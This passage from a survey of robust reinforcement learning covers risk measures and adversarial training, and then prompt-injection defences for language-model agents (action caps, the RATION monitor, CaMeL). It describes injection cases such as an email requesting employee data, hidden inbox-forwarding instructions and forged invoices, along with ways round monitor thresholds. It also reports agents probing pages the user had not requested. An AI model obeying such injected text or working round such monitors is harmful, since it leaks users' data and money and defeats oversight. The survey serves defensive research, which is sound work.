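With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, but the agent can lose at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only if an attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

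The bound suggested a practical method of penalising the agent during training when its actions change a lot between neighbouring observations. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots. Each cell in the table gives the average score without an attack, then under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Half of training under attack | Training with the penalty |
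|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Attacking the agent during training, as is standard for image classifiers, left it unable to walk even when nobody attacked. The penalty worked much better, although Hopper still lost 60% of its score.

### Tracking which states are possible

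An agent trained with the penalty still treats each observation as if it were true. Sun and Zheng's agent instead works out which true states could lie behind the observation. It assumes that a false observation is at most a distance ε from the true state, and keeps a set M of the states it could be in. At each step it does the following:

1. It removes from M every state more than ε away from the new observation.
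2. It takes the action that achieves max_a min_{m ∈ M} Q(m, a), where Q(m, a) is the learned value of action a in state m.
3. It replaces M with all the states that this action could lead to from any state in M.

A five-by-five grid used by Venkatesh and colleagues is a good example. Let (r, c) be the cell in row r and column c, counting from 0 at the top left. Reaching the gold at (0, 3) adds 10 points, reaching the bomb at (4, 3) subtracts 10, and either one ends the game. Every other move subtracts 1. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it.

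Suppose the agent is at (4, 2), just left of the bomb, and the attacker reports (4, 1). As far as the agent can tell, it could be in any of four cells. The values below are for an agent that plays perfectly after this move.

| Possible cell | Value of moving up | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | −10 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Lowest | 4 | −10 |

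An agent that believed the report would be indifferent between the two moves, and might step onto the bomb. The maximin agent moves up, since moving left or down is worth only 3 at worst. It must now be at (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2) or (2, 1). If the attacker next reports (3, 3), only (3, 2) is close enough, so the agent can work out exactly where it is from the false report. A more careful attacker would report (3, 1), which is consistent with all four cells, so the agent would stay as uncertain as before.

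Unlike the belief in a POMDP, the set M doesn't assign probabilities to states, because the attacker chooses the observation by a rule that the agent doesn't know and that may change. The agent can still rule states out. If its model of the environment is correct and the attacker stays within ε, the true state always remains in M, but an attacker who exceeds ε can make the agent rule it out.

The agent learns the values Q in a safe training environment, where it has access to the true state and a simulated attacker supplies the observations. After each step it makes the update

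Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ Q(s′, π(ω(s′))) ].

Here ω(s′) is the most damaging observation the attacker could show in the next state s′, and π(ω(s′)) is the agent's cautious response to it. Ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′ instead.

This update need not converge because both π and ω depend on Q. A small change in Q can make the agent switch to a different action, with a very different value in the true state. Sun and Zheng give an example with two tables of values that differ by at most 10. The agent's cautious choice is action 1 under the first table and action 2 under the second, and these choices have values 11 and 0 in the next state. After one update with γ = 0.95, the tables differ by at least 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, so they have moved further apart.

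Sun and Zheng prove an upper bound on the eventual loss for a closely related algorithm, provided that rewards and transitions change smoothly from state to state. The bound is proportional to ε, but it also contains the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 at γ = 0.99. It also grows with the number of states, so it is a weak guarantee for large problems.

In large problems, the agent also cannot calculate M exactly. Sun and Zheng's agents used a neural network to guess a sample of possible states from the history. For video games, they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the attacker's changes from the screen. With these approximations, M is no longer guaranteed to contain the true state.

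The 2024 experiments compared the method with an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network in place of the table, and with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The scores below are averages over ten games against a trained attacker with a large budget.

| Task | Ordinary DQN | DQN with penalty | Maximin over possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous grid | −36 | −68 | 177 |
| Pong | −21 | −20 | 19 |
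| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the new agent won almost every point while the others lost almost every one. On the grid, against a simpler attack, maximin alone scored −71 and state tracking alone scored 46, but together they scored 176. In Pong, cleaning the image was enough to score 18.8 without maximin. This worked so well because the attacks changed individual pixels, producing screens that could never occur in the game. Later sections cover attackers who avoid producing impossible screens, and how Venkatesh and colleagues traced most of the grid agent's protection to the maximin rule at decision time.

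### Training against a strong attacker

Attacking an agent during training failed in the 2020 experiments, but researchers have since found better methods. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP with the agent's losses as rewards, so reinforcement learning can train a strong attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposed alternating between training the attacker and training the agent. Venkatesh and colleagues note that this can produce a robust agent, but that training both takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

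Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training a separate attacker. They consider attacks that change the agent's action after it has chosen, for example by adding up to ε to a motor command. The agent learns worst-case values directly through the update

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ E_s′ [ min_{|δ| ≤ ε} E_a′ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ],

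where δ is the attacker's change, a′ is the agent's next action and E denotes an average over the variable in its subscript. For a fixed policy this is a contraction, and Nie and colleagues prove that alternating it with improvements to the policy leads to the best policy against such attacks. The problem is easier than with false observations because the agent knows the true state and can choose its action for each state separately. The proof does not cover the neural-network versions used in the experiments, which only approximate the worst δ. These versions also give roughly equal weight to ordinary and worst-case values.

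The experiments again used simulated robots. Each cell gives the score without an attack and then under the strongest attack.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with worst-case values |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,964 / −114 | 3,135 / 523 |
| Walker2d | 4,324 / 1,319 | 4,705 / 1,936 |
| Hopper | 3,180 / 1,473 | 3,413 / 2,575 |

The new agents did better both with and without an attack, but the strongest attack still cut their score on Walker2d by 59%. The evidence that they beat other methods on Walker2d under attack is weak, because their lead of 521 over the best rival's 1,415 is no larger than its standard error. On Hopper, their advantage over the best rival is more than three times the standard error. In separate tests with another learning method, training an attacker alongside the agent did badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. That agent scored 1,461 without an attack, compared with 9,745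 for ordinary training and 12,088 for the method of Nie and colleagues.

An attacker that is too strong can leave the agent with nothing to learn. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker completely scrambles its observations there, the agent cannot cross however long it trains, although the same attack on open ground would be useful practice. The paper therefore adjusts the attacker's strength to the situation. It allows an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

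Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst),

where Q_clean is the best achievable value without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable value under the worst attack, and α is now the share of the difference that must remain within reach. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.6 rules out any attack that would push its value below 68.

In a small grid world with a large set of possible attacks, an agent that planned for the worst case never went to the goal, much as the payment agent never paid. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal and still accounted for the attacks.

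The main experiments continued the training of an existing HalfCheetah agent for 30 million steps under attacks on its observations. Nobody can calculate the best achievable values for such a robot, so a neural network estimated them using a slowly updated copy of the agent. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength coped with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 scored higher at every strength tested and without an attack. Each setting had only three training runs, and none of these experiments included attacks on how the robot moves.

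## Risk measures and sets of probabilities as a middle course

If an estimated 2% of instructions are forged, an agent that trusts the estimate pays every invoice, and a worst-case agent pays none. Many researchers want an agent between these two, one that uses the estimate but guards against errors in it up to a limited size. Risk measures and ambiguity sets are two ways to set that limit.

### Averaging over the worst cases

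A risk measure summarises a range of possible outcomes in a single number that gives extra weight to the bad ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that CVaR is considered a gold standard in banking regulation.

In the payment example, suppose the agent judges each action by its average payoff in the worst 10% of cases. If it pays at once, these are the 2% of instructions that are forged, at −100 each, and another 8% that are genuine, at 10 each. The average is (2 × −100 + 8 × 10) / 10 = −12. The same calculation gives 5 for verifying and 0 for ignoring, so the agent verifies.

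Value at risk, an older measure, depends only on the outcome at the boundary of the worst 10%. In that outcome the invoice is genuine, so value at risk is 10 for paying and 7 for verifying, and the agent would pay the invoice no matter how much a forgery would cost. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prefer CVaR because it includes rare disasters beyond the boundary.

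The values −12, 5 and 0 are also the ordinary expected values when 20% of instructions are forgeries, ten times the estimate. This follows from a general equivalence. If Z is the outcome, P its estimated distribution and α the fraction of cases, then

CVaR_α(Z) = min_ξ Σ_ω ξ(ω) P(ω) Z(ω), with 0 ≤ ξ(ω) ≤ 1/α and Σ_ω ξ(ω) P(ω) = 1.

An adversary can multiply the probability of each case ω by a factor ξ(ω), but no factor can exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. When α is 10%, the limit is 10. The adversary then does the most harm by multiplying the probabilities of the worst tenth of cases by 10, which brings their total to 1 and leaves nothing for the rest. Maximising CVaR is therefore the same as planning against an adversary limited in this way.

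At α = 100%, the adversary can change nothing, and CVaR is the ordinary expected value. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. When the forgery rate is 2%, the payment agent verifies at any α between about 3% and 67%, so the designer does not have to choose α precisely.

### Charging the adversary for each change

Entropic risk weights outcomes through an exponential, so large losses dominate:

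−(1/η) ln E_P[exp(−ηZ)].

The number η > 0 sets the degree of caution. When η is small, this is roughly the average outcome minus η/2 times the variance of the outcome.

Entropic risk also has an equivalent adversary, who may choose any distribution Q but pays for departing from P. The charge depends on relative entropy, D(Q‖P) = Σ_ω Q(ω) ln[Q(ω)/P(ω)], which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the identity

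−(1/η) ln E_P[exp(−ηZ)] = min_Q { E_Q[Z] + (1/η) D(Q‖P) }.

The adversary's best choice makes each outcome's probability proportional to P(ω) × exp(−ηZ(ω)). With η = 0.02, the adversary raises the probability of forgery from 2% to about 16% if the agent pays at once, but only to 2.4% if the agent verifies, because a forgery does little harm in that case. Paying scores about 2.6 and verifying about 6.8, so the agent verifies.

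A designer can also set a fixed limit on this adversary's relative entropy instead of penalizing it. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the two forms are equivalent for a broad class of risk measures, with the penalty acting as a penalty for exceeding the limit. The version of entropic risk with a fixed limit is called entropic value at risk. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines it at level α by the limit D(Q‖P) ≤ −ln α.

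At α = 10%, the budget is about 2.3, which lets the adversary raise the probability of forgery from 2% to about 73.5%. Verifying is then worth slightly less than zero, so the agent ignores every invoice. An α of 10% therefore makes the agent far more cautious here than it does with CVaR. To keep the adversary from raising the probability above 20%, the designer would have to cut the budget to about 0.3.

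Entropic risk also depends on the units in which the designer measures value. If every value in the payment table were ten times as large and η stayed at 0.02, the score for paying would fall from 2.6 to about −804. CVaR would also become ten times as large, going from −12 to −120. This proportional scaling is one requirement for a coherent risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CVaR is coherent and entropic risk is not.

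### Refusing to choose one distribution

An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions that the agent considers possible without choosing among them. The agent then looks for the action that achieves

max_a min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[u(a)].

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it in 1989 by keeping most of the usual axioms of expected utility but allowing people to prefer hedging when they do not know the odds. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms behaves as if they had a set of priors and judged each action by the one least favourable to it. CVaR is a special case in which the set contains every distribution that the limited adversary could produce.

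The payment agent followed this rule when it chose to verify because forgeries might make up anywhere from 0 to 5% of instructions. A Bayesian who considered every rate in that range equally likely would use the average of 2.5%, value paying at 7.25 and verifying at 6.75, and pay. The agent's decision to verify depends entirely on the upper end of the range, and if the agent lowered that from 5% to 2.5%, it would pay too.

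*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule with two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism reset both probabilities every round. The maxmin agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed an average of 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first machine kept paying more, since an adversary might be luring it. The comparison favoured the maxmin agent because each Bayesian agent began certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the maxmin agent.

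Distributionally robust methods usually build the set around an estimate P from data, for example by including every distribution Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses such a set when training a language model on human feedback. Stretches of text with a high loss receive exponentially more weight, as bad outcomes do under entropic risk. The adversary here is only a mathematical device for finding the model's weak points.

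### One budget for a whole task

In a task with many steps, the agent can apply CVaR to its total return. Chow and colleagues worked out what the equivalent adversary may do. At each step t, it multiplies the probability of the next state by a factor δ_t. Along every possible history, the factors must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

The lowest expected return under this constraint equals the CVaR of the return. An adversary who uses the whole budget early has none left, whereas in a robust MDP with rectangular sets the adversary gets a fresh budget at every step.

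For example, the chance that two independent instructions are both forgeries is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. An adversary who can multiply each probability by ten can raise this to 4%, but one limited to a total factor of ten over the whole history can raise it only to 0.4%. Grand-Clément adds that the CVaR adversary chooses among distributions over whole histories, so these distributions do not directly form the uncertainty set of a robust MDP.

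Chow and colleagues tested their method on a robot crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. They planned one route for the lowest expected cost and another for CVaR at 11%. They then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5, to imitate an inaccurate map. In 400 runs, the expected-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times, while the cost of successful trips was only about 4% higher with CVaR. However, the map errors were random, whereas an attacker could have placed obstacles on the robot's planned route.

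To find these policies, the algorithm tracks the remaining risk level along with the state. Chow and colleagues believed that it would find the best policy if it divided the risk levels finely enough, but Hau and colleagues disproved this with a small counterexample. The agent must commit to a policy before the adversary divides its budget, but the algorithm in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing the division. Godbout and Durand showed that the resulting value can overstate a policy's true CVaR, a dangerous error in a safety method. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and recommended training a separate policy for each level of interest.

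The equivalence between CVaR and the limited adversary still holds despite the counterexample. The robot's results also hold, because Chow and colleagues counted the failures directly. Hau and colleagues point out that algorithms that track the reward collected so far do not have this flaw.

More recent methods continue both lines of work. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) adds a budget variable to the state and gives a form of Q-learning that converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its training on an adversary with one budget for the whole trajectory.

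### Letting evidence move the set

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined ambiguity sets with Bayesian learning. Their agent starts with a prior over the transition probabilities and updates it after each episode. It then plans for the worst distribution p that is close to the posterior mean p̄:

Σ_s′ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ.

Suppose the payment agent's posterior mean for forgeries is 2% and ψ is 0.04. The set then runs from 0 to 4%, because the distance counts both a two-point rise in forgeries and the matching fall in genuine instructions. In the worst case, paying is worth 5.6 and verifying 6.6, so the agent verifies. If it later finds more forgeries, the whole range moves up.

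The agent also explores, favouring actions whose worst-case value is still uncertain. Derman and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated Mars rover that had 200 steps to reach a goal. In training, each move towards the goal carried a 0.5% risk of ending the mission. An ordinary robust agent, planning against 15 risks drawn from between 0 and 1, never reached the goal because it avoided moving towards it at all. The new agent reached the goal both at the training risk of 0.5% and at a risk of 20%.

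The rover experiment provides little evidence about sets built from a posterior, because the neural-network version of the agent kept its set fixed and added only the exploration bonus. Derman and colleagues tested the full method on a seven-state problem in which an adversary repeatedly changed the chance of a reward. The full method collected more reward than an agent that explored in a similar way but made no allowance for an adversary.

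In newer work, the set also shrinks. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), the agent first treats every known type of threat as possible at each location and plans for the worst of them. As observations rule out types, it moves to faster and less cautious routes. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a credible interval (a range that contains the unknown quantity with a chosen posterior probability) and makes it shrink over time, which helps keep the controlled system stable.

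Shrinking the set of possibilities works well when the unknown quantity doesn't change. A patient attacker, like the hijacked purchasing assistant that begins with ten ordinary requests, could behave well until the agent has removed the hostile type from its set. If the agent never restores removed types, its plans won't account for the later attack.

### Caution about the model and about chance

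An agent can do badly through bad luck in an environment it understands, or because it is wrong about which environment it is in. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) addresses both risks with one risk measure. The agent maximises the CVaR of its total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the state includes the history of observations and therefore the agent's belief about the transition probabilities.

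The equivalent adversary can divide its budget between making bad worlds more likely and making bad events within each world more likely. In the earlier example, the purchasing assistant has a 2% chance of being hijacked, and a hijacked assistant sends fraudulent requests half the time, so the chance of a fraudulent request is 1%. With a budget of ten, the adversary could multiply the chance of hijacking by five and the chance of fraud by a hijacked assistant by two, which raises the chance of a fraudulent request to 10%.

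In one experiment, Rigter and colleagues had a car choose among types of road whose travel times it did not know. They ran 2,000 trips with each method and scored each trip as 80 points for arriving minus the time taken.

| What the agent maximised | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Average of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR at 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
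| CVaR at 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

Maximising CVaR at 3% raised the average of the worst trips by about 18 points but lowered the overall average by about 21. In a betting game with favourable odds, the 3% agent hardly bet and finished with the 10 units it started with. Both experiments drew the true world from the agent's own prior, so neither tested the method against a wrong prior or an attacker. The search algorithm also relies on an extension of Chow and colleagues' disputed result, so it may miss the best policy.

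*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to other measures of performance, using a posterior estimated from a fixed set of data. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent that is risk-averse about its model on average underestimates the true value of its situation. The error grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate. The agent therefore becomes less cautious with experience, which an attacker could exploit by waiting.

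### When none of the agent's hypotheses is true

Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but the real world is too complicated for that, since it contains other agents as complex as the learner. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, therefore allows a hypothesis to be a set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis can be that at most 5% of invoices are forgeries, with no assumption about how the forger chooses them. The agent averages where it has grounds for probabilities and assumes the worst case where it has none. When an observation rules out a possible future, the agent still records the value it had expected there, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind and tested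 it on two slot machines, where in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally lost the player 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knew this figure, while a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The agents could represent every world in the test, so the experiment shows protection against a badly chosen prior but does not test the harder problem of a missing hypothesis. The agent also handles only problems in which actions do not affect later states.

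### Whether the budget fits an attacker

Critics of these methods can object that a budget chosen for chance errors may not match what an attacker can do. Suppose the payment agent's records show that 0.1% of instructions are forgeries. CVaR at 10% protects the agent against a rate of 1%. Verifying only becomes the better choice at 3%, so the agent pays without verifying. A forger who learns this might raise the rate to 5%, fifty times the estimate, and the agent would then be wrong not to verify.

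A larger budget does not help if the model leaves out an attack. Godbout and Durand point out that the CVaR adversary can change an event's probability only if it is above zero, because the adversary multiplies probabilities and any multiple of zero is zero. Relative entropy has the same limitation, because it becomes infinite if Q allows an event that P rules out. If the payment agent's model gives zero probability to a forger answering the supplier's telephone, no value of α will make the agent prepare for that attack. Fixed limits on the agent's actions, which the next section covers, can still restrict the damage.

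Defenders of CVaR can reply that the equivalence holds whatever causes the error, so the guarantee covers malicious changes that stay within the budget. The designer should then base the budget on the threat model, not on past variation. If a forger could raise the rate from 0.1% to at most 5%, the budget must be 50, so α must be 2%, and the agent then verifies. Rigter and colleagues think CVaR has an advantage over training against an adversary, where it is unclear how strong the adversary should be. But a designer who chooses α with an attacker in mind still has to estimate the attacker's strength.

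Adding an ambiguity set can deal with some events to which an estimate assigns zero probability. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a car that can take a shortcut through a hazard it has seldom encountered. An agent that applied CVaR to its best estimate of the crash probability drove unsafely until it had enough observations of the hazard. Another agent applied CVaR to a set of probabilities compatible with those observations and avoided the shortcut from the start. Both agents had the same attitude to risk, so the set accounts for the difference. The designer still had to include a crash among the possible outcomes, and the hazard did not respond to the car.

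Another reply is to separate the attacker's budget from the agent's attitude to chance. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses one risk measure for what other agents may do and another for how the environment may behave. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) limit the total change an attacker can make to the agent's observations and calculate a lower bound on the agent's average score under any change within that limit. They then use entropic risk to vary how risk-averse the agent is during training, while keeping the attacker's limit fixed.

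Moderate risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed score in a simulated moon landing, a pole-balancing task and a machine-maintenance problem, especially when the attacker's limit was large. In the moon landing, the guarantee improved as the risk-aversion setting rose from 0.3 to 0.7, then fell at 0.8. A possible explanation comes from the maintenance problem, where a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too risk-averse, however, wastes money on early repairs. The guarantees assume that the attacker alters only the first observation.

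## Limiting the damage without estimating the attacker

Every method described so far needs some description of the attacker, such as a probability, a list of possible attacks or a budget for errors. Some designers instead restrict what the agent can do, so that it matters less whether the agent recognises an attack.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a strong case for limiting the damage a successful attack can do. The most effective prompt injections now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. In one example from 2025, an email posed as a meeting follow-up and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests. Recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, and filters often lack the context to do it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who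 can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text it has received. David C therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions.

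### What a cap guarantees

Suppose the payment agent can make at most three transfers, each of at most 200 dollars. An attacker who takes complete control of the agent can then steal at most 600 dollars through transfers, whatever the chance of an attack. If that chance is p, the expected loss is at most 600p dollars. A designer who estimates p at 2% when it is really 20% would calculate a maximum expected loss of 12 dollars instead of 120. If the agent had free access to 50,000 dollars, the same error would give a maximum of 1,000 dollars instead of 10,000.

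A cap also makes the agent's decisions less sensitive to its estimate of p, the probability that an invoice is forged. Suppose a cap reduces the cost of paying a forged invoice from 100 to 10. Paying is then worth 10 − 20p and verifying is still worth 7 − 10p, so the threshold for verifying rises from 3% to 30%. An agent that estimates 2% now makes the right choice even if the true probability is 20%.

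Unlike CVaR, the cap also covers attacks that the agent's model leaves out. A bank that allows only three transfers will refuse a fourth no matter what led to the request.

This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the limit and the limit covers every way the agent can spend or transfer money. The limit must also apply across tasks. If each task starts with a new allowance of $600, an attacker who can trigger 100 tasks can take $60,000.

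Some losses happen all at once, as when a single email leaks a password. For such cases, OpenAI looks for combinations of untrusted content and a dangerous capability. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from a conversation, a separate check either requires the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

### A running total of risk

Access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what, usually approves or refuses each action separately. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough for agents, because permitted actions can add up to harm. For example, a planted log entry might make an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

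Du and colleagues therefore propose quantitative risk-based access control, which measures the risk of each action, keeps a running total and compares it with a limit for the task. They trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, and note that few systems have adopted it. Their own system, RATION, works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a language model sorts past requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling. For each category, RATION lists the tools that past runs used. It also records how many tool calls each run made, how many of those calls changed data or contacted outsiders, and how many tokens the run used. The 95th percentile of each quantity becomes a threshold.
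2. When a user makes a request, a language model chooses the category and extracts any limits that the user stated, such as a named recipient, a maximum sum per transfer or a maximum number of emails. It does this before the agent reads any outside material.
3. During the task, a monitor checks every tool call before it takes effect. The monitor is ordinary deterministic software, so no text can persuade it.
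4. If a call breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that is not on the list, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
5. If a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor pauses it and asks the agent to check it against the user's request. The monitor then raises that threshold by half. The agent can drop the call or propose it again.

Only the stated limits and the tool list are firm. A threshold of 20 tool calls rises to 30 after one pause, 45 after two and about 68 after three, so an agent the attacker has fully convinced can keep going.

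Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks. Each cell below gives the result without a defence, then with RATION.

| Benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% / 16.5% | 65.7% / 69.1% | 80.7% / 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 1.4% | 55.1% / 57.3% | 68.3% / 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 0.0% | 58.2% / 76.9% | 86.0% / 83.6% |
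| ASB | 46.8% / 0.0% | 47.5% / 59.0% | 77.8% / 80.0% |

No other defence had both a lower attack success rate and a higher completion rate under attack on any of the benchmarks. A filter that chose the agent's tools in advance reduced attack success on DTap further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of attacked tasks.

All eleven authors have positions at Perplexity, an AI search company, and some also work at Purdue or Rutgers, so the company was testing its own system. The near-zero rates are also weak evidence about current agents. Du and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, on every benchmark except DTap, partly because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack in AgentDyn and AgentDojo even without a defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. On DTap, the hardest benchmark, the agent ran on GPT-5.4, and about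 one attack in six still succeeded.

Most of the protection came from what users had said. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions lowered attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals lowered it further to 9.1%. The tool list then lowered it to 5.9%, and the thresholds to 1.4%. In the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds did not change attack success. The tool list is still useful because it needs no judgement about the agent's reasoning. Singh and colleagues recommended such fixed limits against the tool-switching attacks that their trust agent missed.

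Because RATION relies on stated limits, it does not restrict values that the agent discovers during the task. For example, the request "pay the invoice that arrived this morning" names no account or amount. If the invoice were forged, the agent would pay it in a single transfer, using a permitted tool and a normal number of calls, and the monitor would allow it.

Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor can check little when a tool accepts free-form commands, and that particular industries may need to track other quantities. The thresholds require records of similar past tasks. When Du and colleagues used invented requests to produce these records, attack success changed by less than one percentage point, but the share of ASB tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 48%.

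Du and colleagues also ran an experiment with no attacker, in which they gave an agent 12 tasks where a web page the user had requested was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83% of runs, mostly by probing other pages the user had not mentioned. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe. The sample is small, but the result supports the claim that limits can work without any theory of what caused the bad behaviour.

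### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Another approach prevents untrusted text from reaching the part of the system that decides what to do. Security researchers call this privilege separation. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies it to language-model agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

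- A planner, which is a language model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program for the whole task.
- A reader, which is a language model with no access to tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material.
- An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

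Suppose a user asks for the latest invoice to be paid. The planner writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the transfer. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the instruction has no effect because the program has no such step and the reader cannot send email. A false account number, however, would still reach the payment step. The policy has to block it there, for example by refusing any account number that came from an email. The same policy would also stop the agent from paying a genuine new supplier without human help.

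CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that these policies cannot naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement to close every open ticket before finishing. Their extension, CaMeLoT, builds a model of all the paths the program could take and checks them before any tool runs. A designer could use it to require a telephone call before every payment to a new account. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

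Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the design trusts whatever the user types and that information can leak indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the site's log can learn the number by counting the visits.

CaMeL gives up flexibility, because the planner must write the program before anything has read the documents. In tests by Du and colleagues, CaMeL reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 62.5% to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 86.0% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, where the right next step often depends on what the agent finds, CaMeL completed no tasks even without an attack. On DTap it completed 68.7% of tasks, but 28.4% of attacks succeeded, and the version tested only approximated CaMeL's tracking of data.

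Many benchmarks hide this loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that most test tasks specify everything in the user's request, so a defence that ignores the surrounding context loses little. They built a benchmark of tasks that depend on context and tested eight defences, none of which was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

Planning everything in advance is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a complete program, including branches for what might appear, before it sees the screen. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with others on 400 website tasks, using three recent models. The design completed 13.2% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 55.1%.

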